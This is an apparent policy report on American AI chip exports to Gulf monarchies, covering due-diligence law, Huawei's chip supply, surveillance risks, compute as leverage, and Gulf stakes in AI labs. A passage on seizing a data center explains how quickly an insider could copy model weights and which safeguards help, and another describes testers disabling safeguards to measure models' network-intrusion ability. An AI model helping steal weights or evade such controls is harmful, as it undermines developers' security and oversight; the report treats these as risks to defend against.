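No American law requires a cloud company to review human-rights risks before it opens a region abroad. SMEX has asked Congress to pass a law requiring companies to publish an assessment, a plan to reduce the risks and regular checks on whether the plan works. The law would also cover subsidiaries and subcontractors with access to data.

Europe has gone further. France has required its largest companies to identify and prevent serious abuses since 2017, and Germany has had a similar law for large employers since 2023. Both laws focus on a company's own operations and suppliers, not on what customers do with its products.

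The European Union's 2024 due-diligence directive could reach American cloud companies directly, because it covers foreign firms with large sales in Europe. In early 2026 the EU narrowed it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide sales, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in sales inside the EU. The EU also dropped an EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue, and postponed the duties until July 2029.

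Google, Microsoft and Amazon are large enough to remain covered by the directive. It applies to a company's own operations and subsidiaries, and privacy is among the rights it protects, so Microsoft would probably have to examine how its Saudi subsidiary answers police requests. But its rules on business partners cover suppliers and the distribution of goods, not customers who use a service. A Saudi ministry that rented Microsoft's servers to read intercepted messages would most likely fall outside them. Google's cloud region in Dammam will have been open for more than five and a half years when the duties begin.

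## Whether China would supply what the United States withheld

Supporters of the Gulf sales warn that a buyer who dislikes American terms can turn to China. China could backfill AI chips, meaning replace those the United States withheld, only if it made more than it needs at home and they were good enough. Beijing and Chinese companies would also have to be willing to export the chips, and the Gulf governments would have to accept losing American ones. Cloud services, surveillance equipment and AI models are a separate question because China already supplies them.

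### How many chips China can spare

Huawei makes the Ascend chips that are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand even inside China and therefore had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He added that Huawei sends limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them.

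American export controls cause much of the shortage. They keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has struggled to raise output on its most advanced production lines. Huawei's Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The leading suppliers, in South Korea and the United States, cannot sell their latest versions to Chinese chipmakers. No Chinese manufacturer was making this memory in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei designs the memory for its newest chips itself but has not said who makes it.

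The shortage has raised the price of the best chip Huawei sells, the Ascend 950DT. Huawei recently charged 60% more for it and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. The chip now costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), Inc. Russia reports, citing Reuters.

Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. Huawei is increasing production, but a single Chinese developer, DeepSeek, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia.

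### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table uses figures that Tom's Hardware compiled. Processing speed is in quadrillions of calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, and memory speed is in terabytes a second. The figures for 2027 and later are Huawei's plans.

| Chip | Release | Processing speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 4 | 4.8 |
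| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

On these figures the B300, the processor in the GB300 systems that G42 and Humain are buying, is ten times as fast as the 950DT. Nvidia probably calculated its figures for the H200 and B300 using a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the rated speed, so the real ratio may be closer to five to one.

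Replacing G42's first 35,000 chips would take 175,000 to 350,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, at five to ten for each B300, and would cost $6.5 billion to $13 billion at the current price. Replacing the 300,000 chips promised to Qatar would take 1.5 million to 3 million 950DTs, if the promised chips are as fast as the B300. DeepSeek's whole order would provide only as much computing power as 16,000 to 32,000 B300s.

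Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by linking more of them, up to 15,488 in one system. Such systems use much more electricity for the same work. Cheap energy makes this less of a problem in the Gulf than in most places, but a data center with a fixed power supply would still do much less computing with Huawei's chips.

Software is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Developers have long written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but Huawei's chip-design unit argues that leading laboratories depend on CUDA less than they did two years ago, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mostly to run the finished models. Xu expects many of these developers to begin training on 950DT systems in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande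 en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

Memory speed often matters as much as processing speed when a chip runs a finished model, and the 950DT is close to the H200 on memory. A Gulf government could therefore run AI services on Huawei chips, but it would have great difficulty training a model to rival the American ones. This will remain true for years under Huawei's own plans, since its 2029 chip would have faster memory than the Rubin chip Nvidia is releasing now but less than half the processing speed.

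### Whether Beijing would send them

China has shown that it wants to export AI equipment through a Beijing-backed sales campaign led by Huawei, but its actual offers have been small. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 with a couple of thousand chips. It offered only its second-best chip because it was making too few of the best one. No completed sale is known to have followed.

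In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, most of them from its new 950 series. Together they would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Between November 23 and 30, Washington approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, and Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The combined total for Qatar and Israel is about 250 times the number of chips Huawei offered Egypt.

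The State Department responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt data center that will use Nvidia technology, starting with 20 megawatts. President Xi Jinping had visited Cairo the week before the announcement and agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but the two governments signed no concrete deals, according to Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026). It is unclear what became of Huawei's bid.

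In September 2026 Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C, an older model, for a $494 million government cloud. That would have been the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. In November the United States offered $50 million toward the project, and American companies may take part, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Malaysia kept the right to choose the suppliers.

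Egypt and Malaysia got American attention, and Malaysia got an offer of money, after word spread that they might buy from Huawei. A Gulf government could use the same tactic against a human-rights condition by making American officials worry that it might buy Huawei's chips, even if it did not want them.

### How American chip sales to China affect the supply

Every Nvidia chip that reaches a Chinese company could leave Huawei with one or more chips to sell elsewhere. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that made it easier to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The best chip Huawei sells, the 950DT, scores about 8,000, so the United States is willing to let China buy chips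 more than twice as powerful.

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that the sale will not use up factory capacity needed to supply them. An American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. These conditions protect American buyers, and none of them concerns how Chinese agencies treat people.

One H200 has about as much processing power as two Huawei 950DTs, so the more than 879,000 chips approved for Chinese companies by May 2026 would have met demand for roughly 1.7 million Huawei chips if all had arrived. But few seem to have. ServerNews reports that Nvidia began with small shipments that brought in less than 1% of its data-center revenue, and Chinese officials had been pushing companies toward domestic suppliers. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) describes Huawei and others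 overtaking Nvidia in China. The January rule has therefore probably freed few Ascend chips for export so far, but it could free many if Beijing eased its pressure on companies to buy domestic chips.

The rule does less for Chinese companies in the Gulf, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse chips for Chinese-owned data centers outside China. A Chinese cloud company in Riyadh could not easily get H200s under the rule and would have to rely mainly on Huawei's scarce chips.

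### What the Gulf would lose by switching

Buying Huawei's chips could put a Gulf company in breach of American rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone, anywhere, to buy, use, finance or service an item that they know is tied to such a violation. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues, 2025) explains that buyers should first confirm with the supplier that BIS authorized both the technology used to make the chip and the chip's release from the factory. The only exception is for obtaining a chip to test or take apart.

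The guidance names three models, but its reasoning covers every Chinese-designed chip above the licensing threshold, so the 950 series probably falls under it too. The guidance also makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance.

It is uncertain how strictly Washington would enforce the warning against a friendly government. Malaysia considered the 910C despite the warning, and it is unclear whether American officials raised it with Cairo. But G42 and Humain have far more to lose than Egypt. BIS could end G42's license-free access or revoke Humain's licenses, and American companies that run Gulf data centers would have to worry about servicing forbidden equipment.

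Malaysia's response to a different American rule suggests how much access to Nvidia matters. Its data centers have needed a license for advanced American chips since November 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, and the second finance minister said "we will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Gulf monarchies' data center plans are larger than the Malaysian government's project, and nearly all of them depend on Nvidia.

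Abu Dhabi abandoned its plan to buy the F-35 when France could sell it a good enough fighter. China cannot yet offer chips comparable to Nvidia's, so a complete break with the United States would force the Gulf states to give up most of their AI ambitions. They would more likely keep buying American chips while giving Chinese companies other work, as they do now.

### What China already supplies

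Huawei has run a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, two years before the United States approved Humain's chips. ByteDance and Tencent announced new investments at a Riyadh technology conference in September 2026, according to *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026). The Emirati state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, according to EnterpriseAM. Chinese companies have also built data centers and supplied telecom networks and AI tools for government across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (The Week, 2026). Cloud services are subject to the same chip shortage, but ordinary government databases don't need the newest chips.

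Surveillance equipment is even easier to buy. Huawei's bid in Egypt covered military and surveillance uses. Its partner was iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition and surveillance company on the US Entity List since 2019. In a 102-page presentation, the two companies offered to recognize people and vehicles by checking them against a national population database, and to show a whole city on one screen, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Arabic by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. One slide showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among examples of what the companies called basic video applications.

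Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to withhold, and the strongest now come from Chinese companies. Moonshot AI announced one of them, Kimi K3, in July 2026. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 broke into the whole network once in ten attempts, while the strongest American closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same gap.

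Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about 20 of Huawei's 950DT chips. A Gulf ministry with a modest number of Chinese chips could therefore run a model not far behind the American ones, and no foreign government could switch it off.

Gulf developers have also built on Chinese models. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. G42 had already dropped Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington, but no American condition kept it from using a Chinese model that was free to download. The university has since trained its own base models.

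### What refusing a human-rights condition would cost

If the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Humain that its next chips could not be used for the Saudi security agencies, and Humain refused that condition, Huawei could not supply as many replacements as Humain wants. Humain would then fall behind its plans for gigawatts of data centers. The agencies would lose little, because they could still read a small country's messages with a little over a thousand chips a tenth as fast as Nvidia's, and Huawei offered Egypt almost twice that many.

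The more likely danger is therefore that a buyer would accept the condition but defeat its purpose. Humain could keep its Nvidia chips for commercial work while a Saudi security ministry bought two thousand Ascend chips and downloaded a Chinese model. BIS could discourage this by making Humain's licenses depend on the Saudi government not buying Chinese chips for its security agencies. But an order that small would be hard to detect, and other governments would see the requirement as an attempt to control Saudi procurement.

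It is unclear how China could supply the Gulf states with enough chips before the end of the decade, which weakens the objection that human-rights conditions would drive them to China. Conditions may still fail to stop surveillance, because security agencies could use Chinese tools that are already on sale. Tying chip sales to the release of named prisoners avoids this problem, because a ruler who refused would lose frontier-scale compute that Chinese chips cannot replace.

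### The reply about standards

Supporters of the sales can answer that the number of chips matters less than who installs a country's data centers, because the installer also tends to supply its networks, software and engineers for years afterward. American officials fear that China could dominate AI data centers as it did telecom equipment, where buyers have found Huawei hard to remove. Lawfare adds that the UAE wants to provide AI to countries that cannot build their own, so its choice of equipment could spread to poorer countries that the United States struggles to reach. It argues that Gulf money could help pay for American cloud services there, since Beijing spends more public money than Washington on AI infrastructure abroad.

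These losses could begin well before Huawei matches Nvidia. A government offended by American terms might start by giving its next cloud contract or camera network to Chinese companies. *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a CNN analysis carried by Egypt Independent, argued that many countries may already find China's offer more attractive than the American one.

The argument is strongest for terms that would push a whole country away. It is weaker for a narrow ban on serving named security agencies, because hospitals, banks and developers could still use American equipment. It also depends on the United States using its influence over standards to protect people from surveillance, and the public terms of the Gulf deals contain no such protection. In Egypt, where AI chips have needed an American license since 2023, Washington could write limits on surveillance into a rival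 offer, but it is unclear whether it would. If it didn't, and its offer beat Huawei's, the Egyptian police would switch to American equipment with no new limits on how they used it.

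## What large AI data centers give an absolute monarchy in the long run

A security agency can search a small country's messages with a few racks of chips, so that kind of repression doesn't require the data centers now planned for the Gulf. Opponents of these data centers also fear that, over the next few decades, a ruling family with gigawatts of compute could take over American models, put pressure on other countries, or govern without needing much from its own people.

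### How much compute the Gulf has

In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Everyone else, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf, had roughly 6%. In November 2025 Washington approved 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain, fewer than the estimated 100,000 that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running a month later.

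Property firms count data centers of every kind, including ordinary cloud storage, and measure their capacity by power. Knight Frank put the Middle East's capacity at 1.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets*. The consultancy BCG estimates that the world's data centers needed 86 gigawatts in 2025. The United States has about half of the world's capacity, CTech reports.

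The Gulf plans to have much more data center capacity than it has now. EnterpriseAM cites figures from another property firm, JLL, of 2.2 gigawatts under construction in the Middle East and 12 gigawatts planned. If developers finished all of it by 2030, the region would have about 15 gigawatts, just under 8% of the world demand BCG forecasts for that year. That is unlikely, since JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) forecasts that Europe, the Middle East and Africa together will add only 13 gigawatts by then. Running 15 gigawatts continuously would also take about 131 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, a sixth of what the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

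Autocracy helps absolute monarchies build data centers. Before the war with Iran, a large project in the UAE took about 22 months from approval to running chips, slightly less than in the United States, partly because Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to give data centers priority.

### Hosting, owning and commanding

These totals are a poor measure of a ruler's power, because the chips a country hosts can be different from the chips it owns.

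| Compute | Location | Owner of the chips | Who decides what they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips an Emirati ministry buys for itself | UAE | The state | The state |
| Humain's chips | Saudi Arabia | A state company | The company, within its US license |
| Microsoft's cloud in G42's buildings | UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft, under Emirati and American law |
| Core42's data center in New York | United States | G42's subsidiary | Core42, under American law |

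Hosting data centers still brings some power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host government can tax the operator, make it take local partners and require it to keep data in the country. But the government doesn't automatically control the models that foreign companies train on its soil.

Most of the chips promised to the UAE and Qatar are for American companies, but those companies may not fill the space planned for them. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had signed no lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. If American companies don't lease the space, the Gulf will have less compute than it planned, but its governments will control a larger share of it.

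### Whether a host could seize a data center

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagines AI so capable that one data center would amount to a "country of geniuses". He notes that an undemocratic host country could in principle expropriate the data center and use the AI for its own ends. He ranks this danger below those from China and from democracies that abuse their own AI, because the host could run the models but not develop better ones. He thinks such data centers pose little risk unless they are very large, but on balance he advises caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak. Anthropic's investors include Abu Dhabi and Qatari funds.

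If the Emirati government took over the Abu Dhabi campus, it would control a site that could power about 64,000 of Nvidia's current chips with its first 200 megawatts and about 1.6 million with the full 5 gigawatts. But the government would gain less from the seizure than this capacity implies, because Emirati ministries and G42 have been able to buy chips without a license since July 2026. It would need to seize a data center only to get more chips than it could buy, or to get an American company's closed model.

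The chips would keep working, because Nvidia cannot switch them off remotely. An American operator could delete its model from abroad, but only while it was still connected to the site. Model weights fit into a few terabytes (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, 2025), so an insider with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy three terabytes in 40 minutes. Patel and colleagues recommend hardware that keeps weights away from customers' software, limits on outgoing data, and background checks on staff. These measures work less well against a government that controls the building than against a thief.

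Keeping a seized cluster useful would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, but skilled engineers had to write and maintain it. Many of the UAE's AI workers could leave, since only about 15% of them were educated there, according to an estimate cited in Just Security. The share is more than half in Saudi Arabia and almost 70% in the United States. However, G42 already runs chips in several countries and could probably keep a simple service going.

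If the host openly seized the chips, they would be outdated within a few years, and Washington would sell it no replacements. The host would also risk its investments in the United States and its American military protection. A seizure would make sense only if the next few years of AI matter more than everything after them. Amodei expects AI powerful enough to make that true within several years. Anyone who expects slower change has less reason to worry about an open seizure.

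A gradual takeover is more plausible, and it has a precedent in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia took a 25% share of the American oil company Aramco in 1973, raised it to 60% the next year, and owned all of it by 1980. It paid compensation, and American oil companies kept working with Aramco and buying its oil. An Emirati government could likewise ask American operators to reserve compute for it in emergencies, then to give it a stake in the servers, and then to let its own staff work in the control room, with no single request serious enough to justify a break with Abu Dhabi.

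### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services failed.

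In April, Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second availability zone and went completely offline. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iran said it had hit two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed the damage. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

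On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the damage in Bahrain affected more zones than Amazon's systems could withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions.

Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In April, its armed forces released a video with a map of the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emirati planners are now considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Perimeter walls and server protection add an estimated 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center, and burying it would add much more. Phillips-Robins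 and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that state funds that can wait decades for returns will not retreat because of a successful missile strike, and points to Ukraine, which expanded its defense-technology industry under bombardment. But Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Fattah and colleagues that without long commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Both could be right, since Gulf governments can pay for the buildings but cannot make Microsoft or OpenAI rent them.

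The strikes weaken the case that Gulf compute will make its owners powerful abroad, because a hostile neighbor can destroy it with drones. But the strikes may also make the compute harder to monitor, if owners respond by building data centers inside mountains. Analysts have used satellite images to follow work on the Abu Dhabi campus, and they would learn much less from images of an underground site.

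### Compute as a source of influence, like oil

Oil gave the Gulf monarchies influence far beyond their size. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country something like the power of an OPEC member, if others believed the country would take that share offline. In late 1973, Arab producers cut oil output by about 7% of the world total, and the price almost quadrupled within months.

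The comparison works in one respect, which is that losing several gigawatts of computing at once would push up prices everywhere. Nobody can stockpile computing the way governments stockpile oil, and there is little spare capacity to rent. CTech reported a forecast that 97% of data center space worldwide would be occupied by the end of 2025.

In other respects compute is a much weaker weapon than oil. The Arab oil producers could order a cut in output themselves, but a Gulf government that wanted to withhold compute would have to cut off the American operators that hold most of it, and they could move much of the work elsewhere. Amazon's customers did so in a few months, under fire. Chips also lose value over time, unlike oil left in the ground, so a government that withheld compute from the United States would then need new chips from it.

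*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI deals with an earlier stage of the oil industry, when foreign companies held exclusive rights to oil-producing land and local rulers controlled little of what happened there. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk for governments that buy "sovereign AI" from foreign firms. The analogy is limited, they note, because oil companies came for something the host already had, whereas AI companies sell the host something it lacks.

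Gulf governments may find it easier to influence poorer countries that rent their compute. If an African government ran its tax and health systems on G42's servers, it might hesitate to condemn the UAE over Sudan, even without a threat from Abu Dhabi. Governments that host data centers also gain some say over how AI companies behave. OpenAI's plan to adapt ChatGPT to Emirati content law is an early example.

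### Rulers who need fewer people

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", a government that lives on money its people did not earn. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied the idea to the Arab oil monarchies in the 1980s. A ruler who depends on taxes has to keep people working and paying, which gives them something to bargain with. Oil money comes from foreign buyers, takes few workers to produce and goes straight to the ruler. He can provide jobs and free services while keeping taxes low, and people have little to withhold if he ignores them.

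The evidence for this theory is mixed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments use oil money to buy off demands for a say in government and to pay for larger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in a 2011 study and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Oil-rich Kuwait had an elected parliament with real powers for most of the period from 1963 until the emir suspended it in 2024. Oil seems to make it easier for an autocrat to stay in power, but not to guarantee it.

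In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to every country. They argue that governments serve people partly because they need people's labor, taxes and military service. As AI does more of this work, governments will have less reason to listen to them, even if nobody plans a coup. The process could be slow, with each step looking like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

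An oil monarch still needs people to run his ministries and obey his orders. On January 31, 2011, Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned 11 days later. Amodei writes that autocrats today are limited by what the humans who carry out their orders are willing to do, and he fears that a handful of people could one day operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that economic growth has required skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and that an effective army can become a rival to the ruler.

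Gulf rulers have already loosened some of these limits without AI. Most residents of the UAE are foreigners, whom the government can deport if they cause trouble. When protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy in March 2011, Saudi troops and Emirati police came to support it. AI could change more in Saudi Arabia, where citizens are a majority and many work for the state. But if the rentier theory is right, many of those jobs exist to buy loyalty, and the king would still have a reason to pay people whose work AI could do.

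Replacing a government's staff with AI takes a lot of compute, unlike using AI to read messages. If a million AI agents did the work of a million officials, each using 10 million tokens a day, they would need about 116,000 chips running at 1,000 tokens a second each. That is more than three times the number the United States approved for G42 in November 2025. A limit on chips could therefore delay the replacement of officials.

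Compute itself is less likely than oil to become a source of rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a fully used 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, so a 5-gigawatt campus would earn close to $10 billion a month. But chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building a data center, and owners have to replace them every few years. Nvidia would keep much of this revenue, and American tenants would keep more of it.

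A ruler who replaced his officials with AI agents would no longer depend on those officials, but he would need the US government's permission to keep buying chips. That would give Washington more influence over him than it has now, as long as no other country could supply comparable chips. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even people at the top could lose control if AI systems ran so much of the state that nobody could still understand or redirect it.

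## Gulf money in AI companies and the influence it could buy

Gulf governments also own shares in the American companies that build frontier models. A monarchy that cannot train a leading model itself might hope to gain some say over one this way. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

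### What the funds own

The funds rarely disclose how much they invest, so the table gives the size of each funding round instead.

| Investor | Company | Known investments | Fund's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International, an Abu Dhabi state fund | Anthropic | March 2024, shares sold by FTX | $500 million |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 ($30 billion round), May 2026 ($65 billion) | Undisclosed |
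| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 ($6.6 billion), March 2026 ($122 billion) | Undisclosed |
| MGX | xAI | December 2024 ($6 billion), January 2026 ($20 billion) | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | September 2025 ($13 billion), February and May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| QIA | xAI | December 2024, January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Humain | xAI | Early 2026 | $3 billion |
| Kingdom Holding, a Saudi company partly owned by the state | xAI | Two rounds in 2024 | About $800 million |

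SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's investors now hold SpaceX shares. No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX.

Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for its public share sale, on October 26, 2026. American rules require a company to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Anthropic named no Gulf investor and mentioned the region only among places where its securities could be marketed, EnterpriseAM reports. Amazon and Alphabet were the only significant outside shareholders it disclosed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. But at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, the top of Anthropic's price range, a fund could own tens of billions of dollars of stock and stay below the 5% threshold.

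MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably smaller than that of GIC, Singapore's state fund. GIC owns about 1% after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). GIC led the February funding round and co-led the one in May, while MGX co-led in February but only took part in May.

The older Abu Dhabi stake may be worth more. Data Center Dynamics reported that FTX, a bankrupt crypto exchange, sold two-thirds of its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic for about $880 million, and that ATIC bought the largest part. ATIC's $500 million would have bought roughly 3% of the company. Later funding rounds and the public offering would have diluted this to about 2% at most, which could be worth close to $30 billion if ATIC kept every share.

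### Amodei's memo

When FTX's shares in Anthropic were for sale in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report summarized by The Block. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei's main reason for seeking Gulf investment was the cost of competing. He thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He would have preferred that no AI company take the money. But the others were taking it, and he described "a race to the bottom" in which companies gained by moving closer to Gulf governments (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*).

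Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that refusing ever to let a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports. He was more worried about what the investors might ask for later. Anthropic would accept only "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" investments that gave them no leverage, but he expected Anthropic's hope of raising more from them in future rounds to give them "some soft power". He also feared that they might not provide the largest sums without further concessions.

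It is hard to judge how badly Anthropic needed the money. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's later funding rounds drew dozens of investors and that more than 300 have backed it in all, so the Gulf's contribution looks replaceable. But Anthropic was much smaller when Amodei wrote the memo, and he could not have known that its annualized revenue would reach $14 billion by the following February.

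### What a passive stake allows

A passive minority stake carries few votes and usually no board seat, but it may still give the investor influence over managers who want more money from that investor or prefer not to offend it.

Votes and board seats would give a Gulf fund almost no influence at Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and Class A shareholders split the other 49.9%. A fund with just under 5% of the Class A shares would cast about 2.5% of the votes. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

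**Information.** Large investors in private companies often negotiate a right to regular financial reports. The terms that MGX and QIA received are not public. A security agency would learn little from financial reports. It would care much more about a model's unreleased capabilities or the names of banned users, which investors don't normally get. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so securities rules also generally stop it from giving favored shareholders important information before everyone else. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially and will not list before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, so outsiders cannot yet see who owns it.

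The soft power Amodei described comes from the prospect of investment in the next funding round, and it depends on how easily the company could raise money elsewhere. Anthropic planned to raise up to $90 billion from its public offering and a private sale to technology companies, so it now needs MGX much less. OpenAI may need MGX more, because a fund that can invest a very large sum without waiting for other investors is more valuable to a company that is struggling to meet its fundraising goal. In early November, OpenAI secured about $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion, after an earlier goal of at least $30 billion.

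**Commercial contracts.** An investor who is also a customer or landlord can threaten to withdraw revenue or buildings. MGX helped fund OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, and G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, so Sheikh Tahnoon's companies are both shareholders in OpenAI and its hosts. Humain agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data center with xAI, then invested in xAI.

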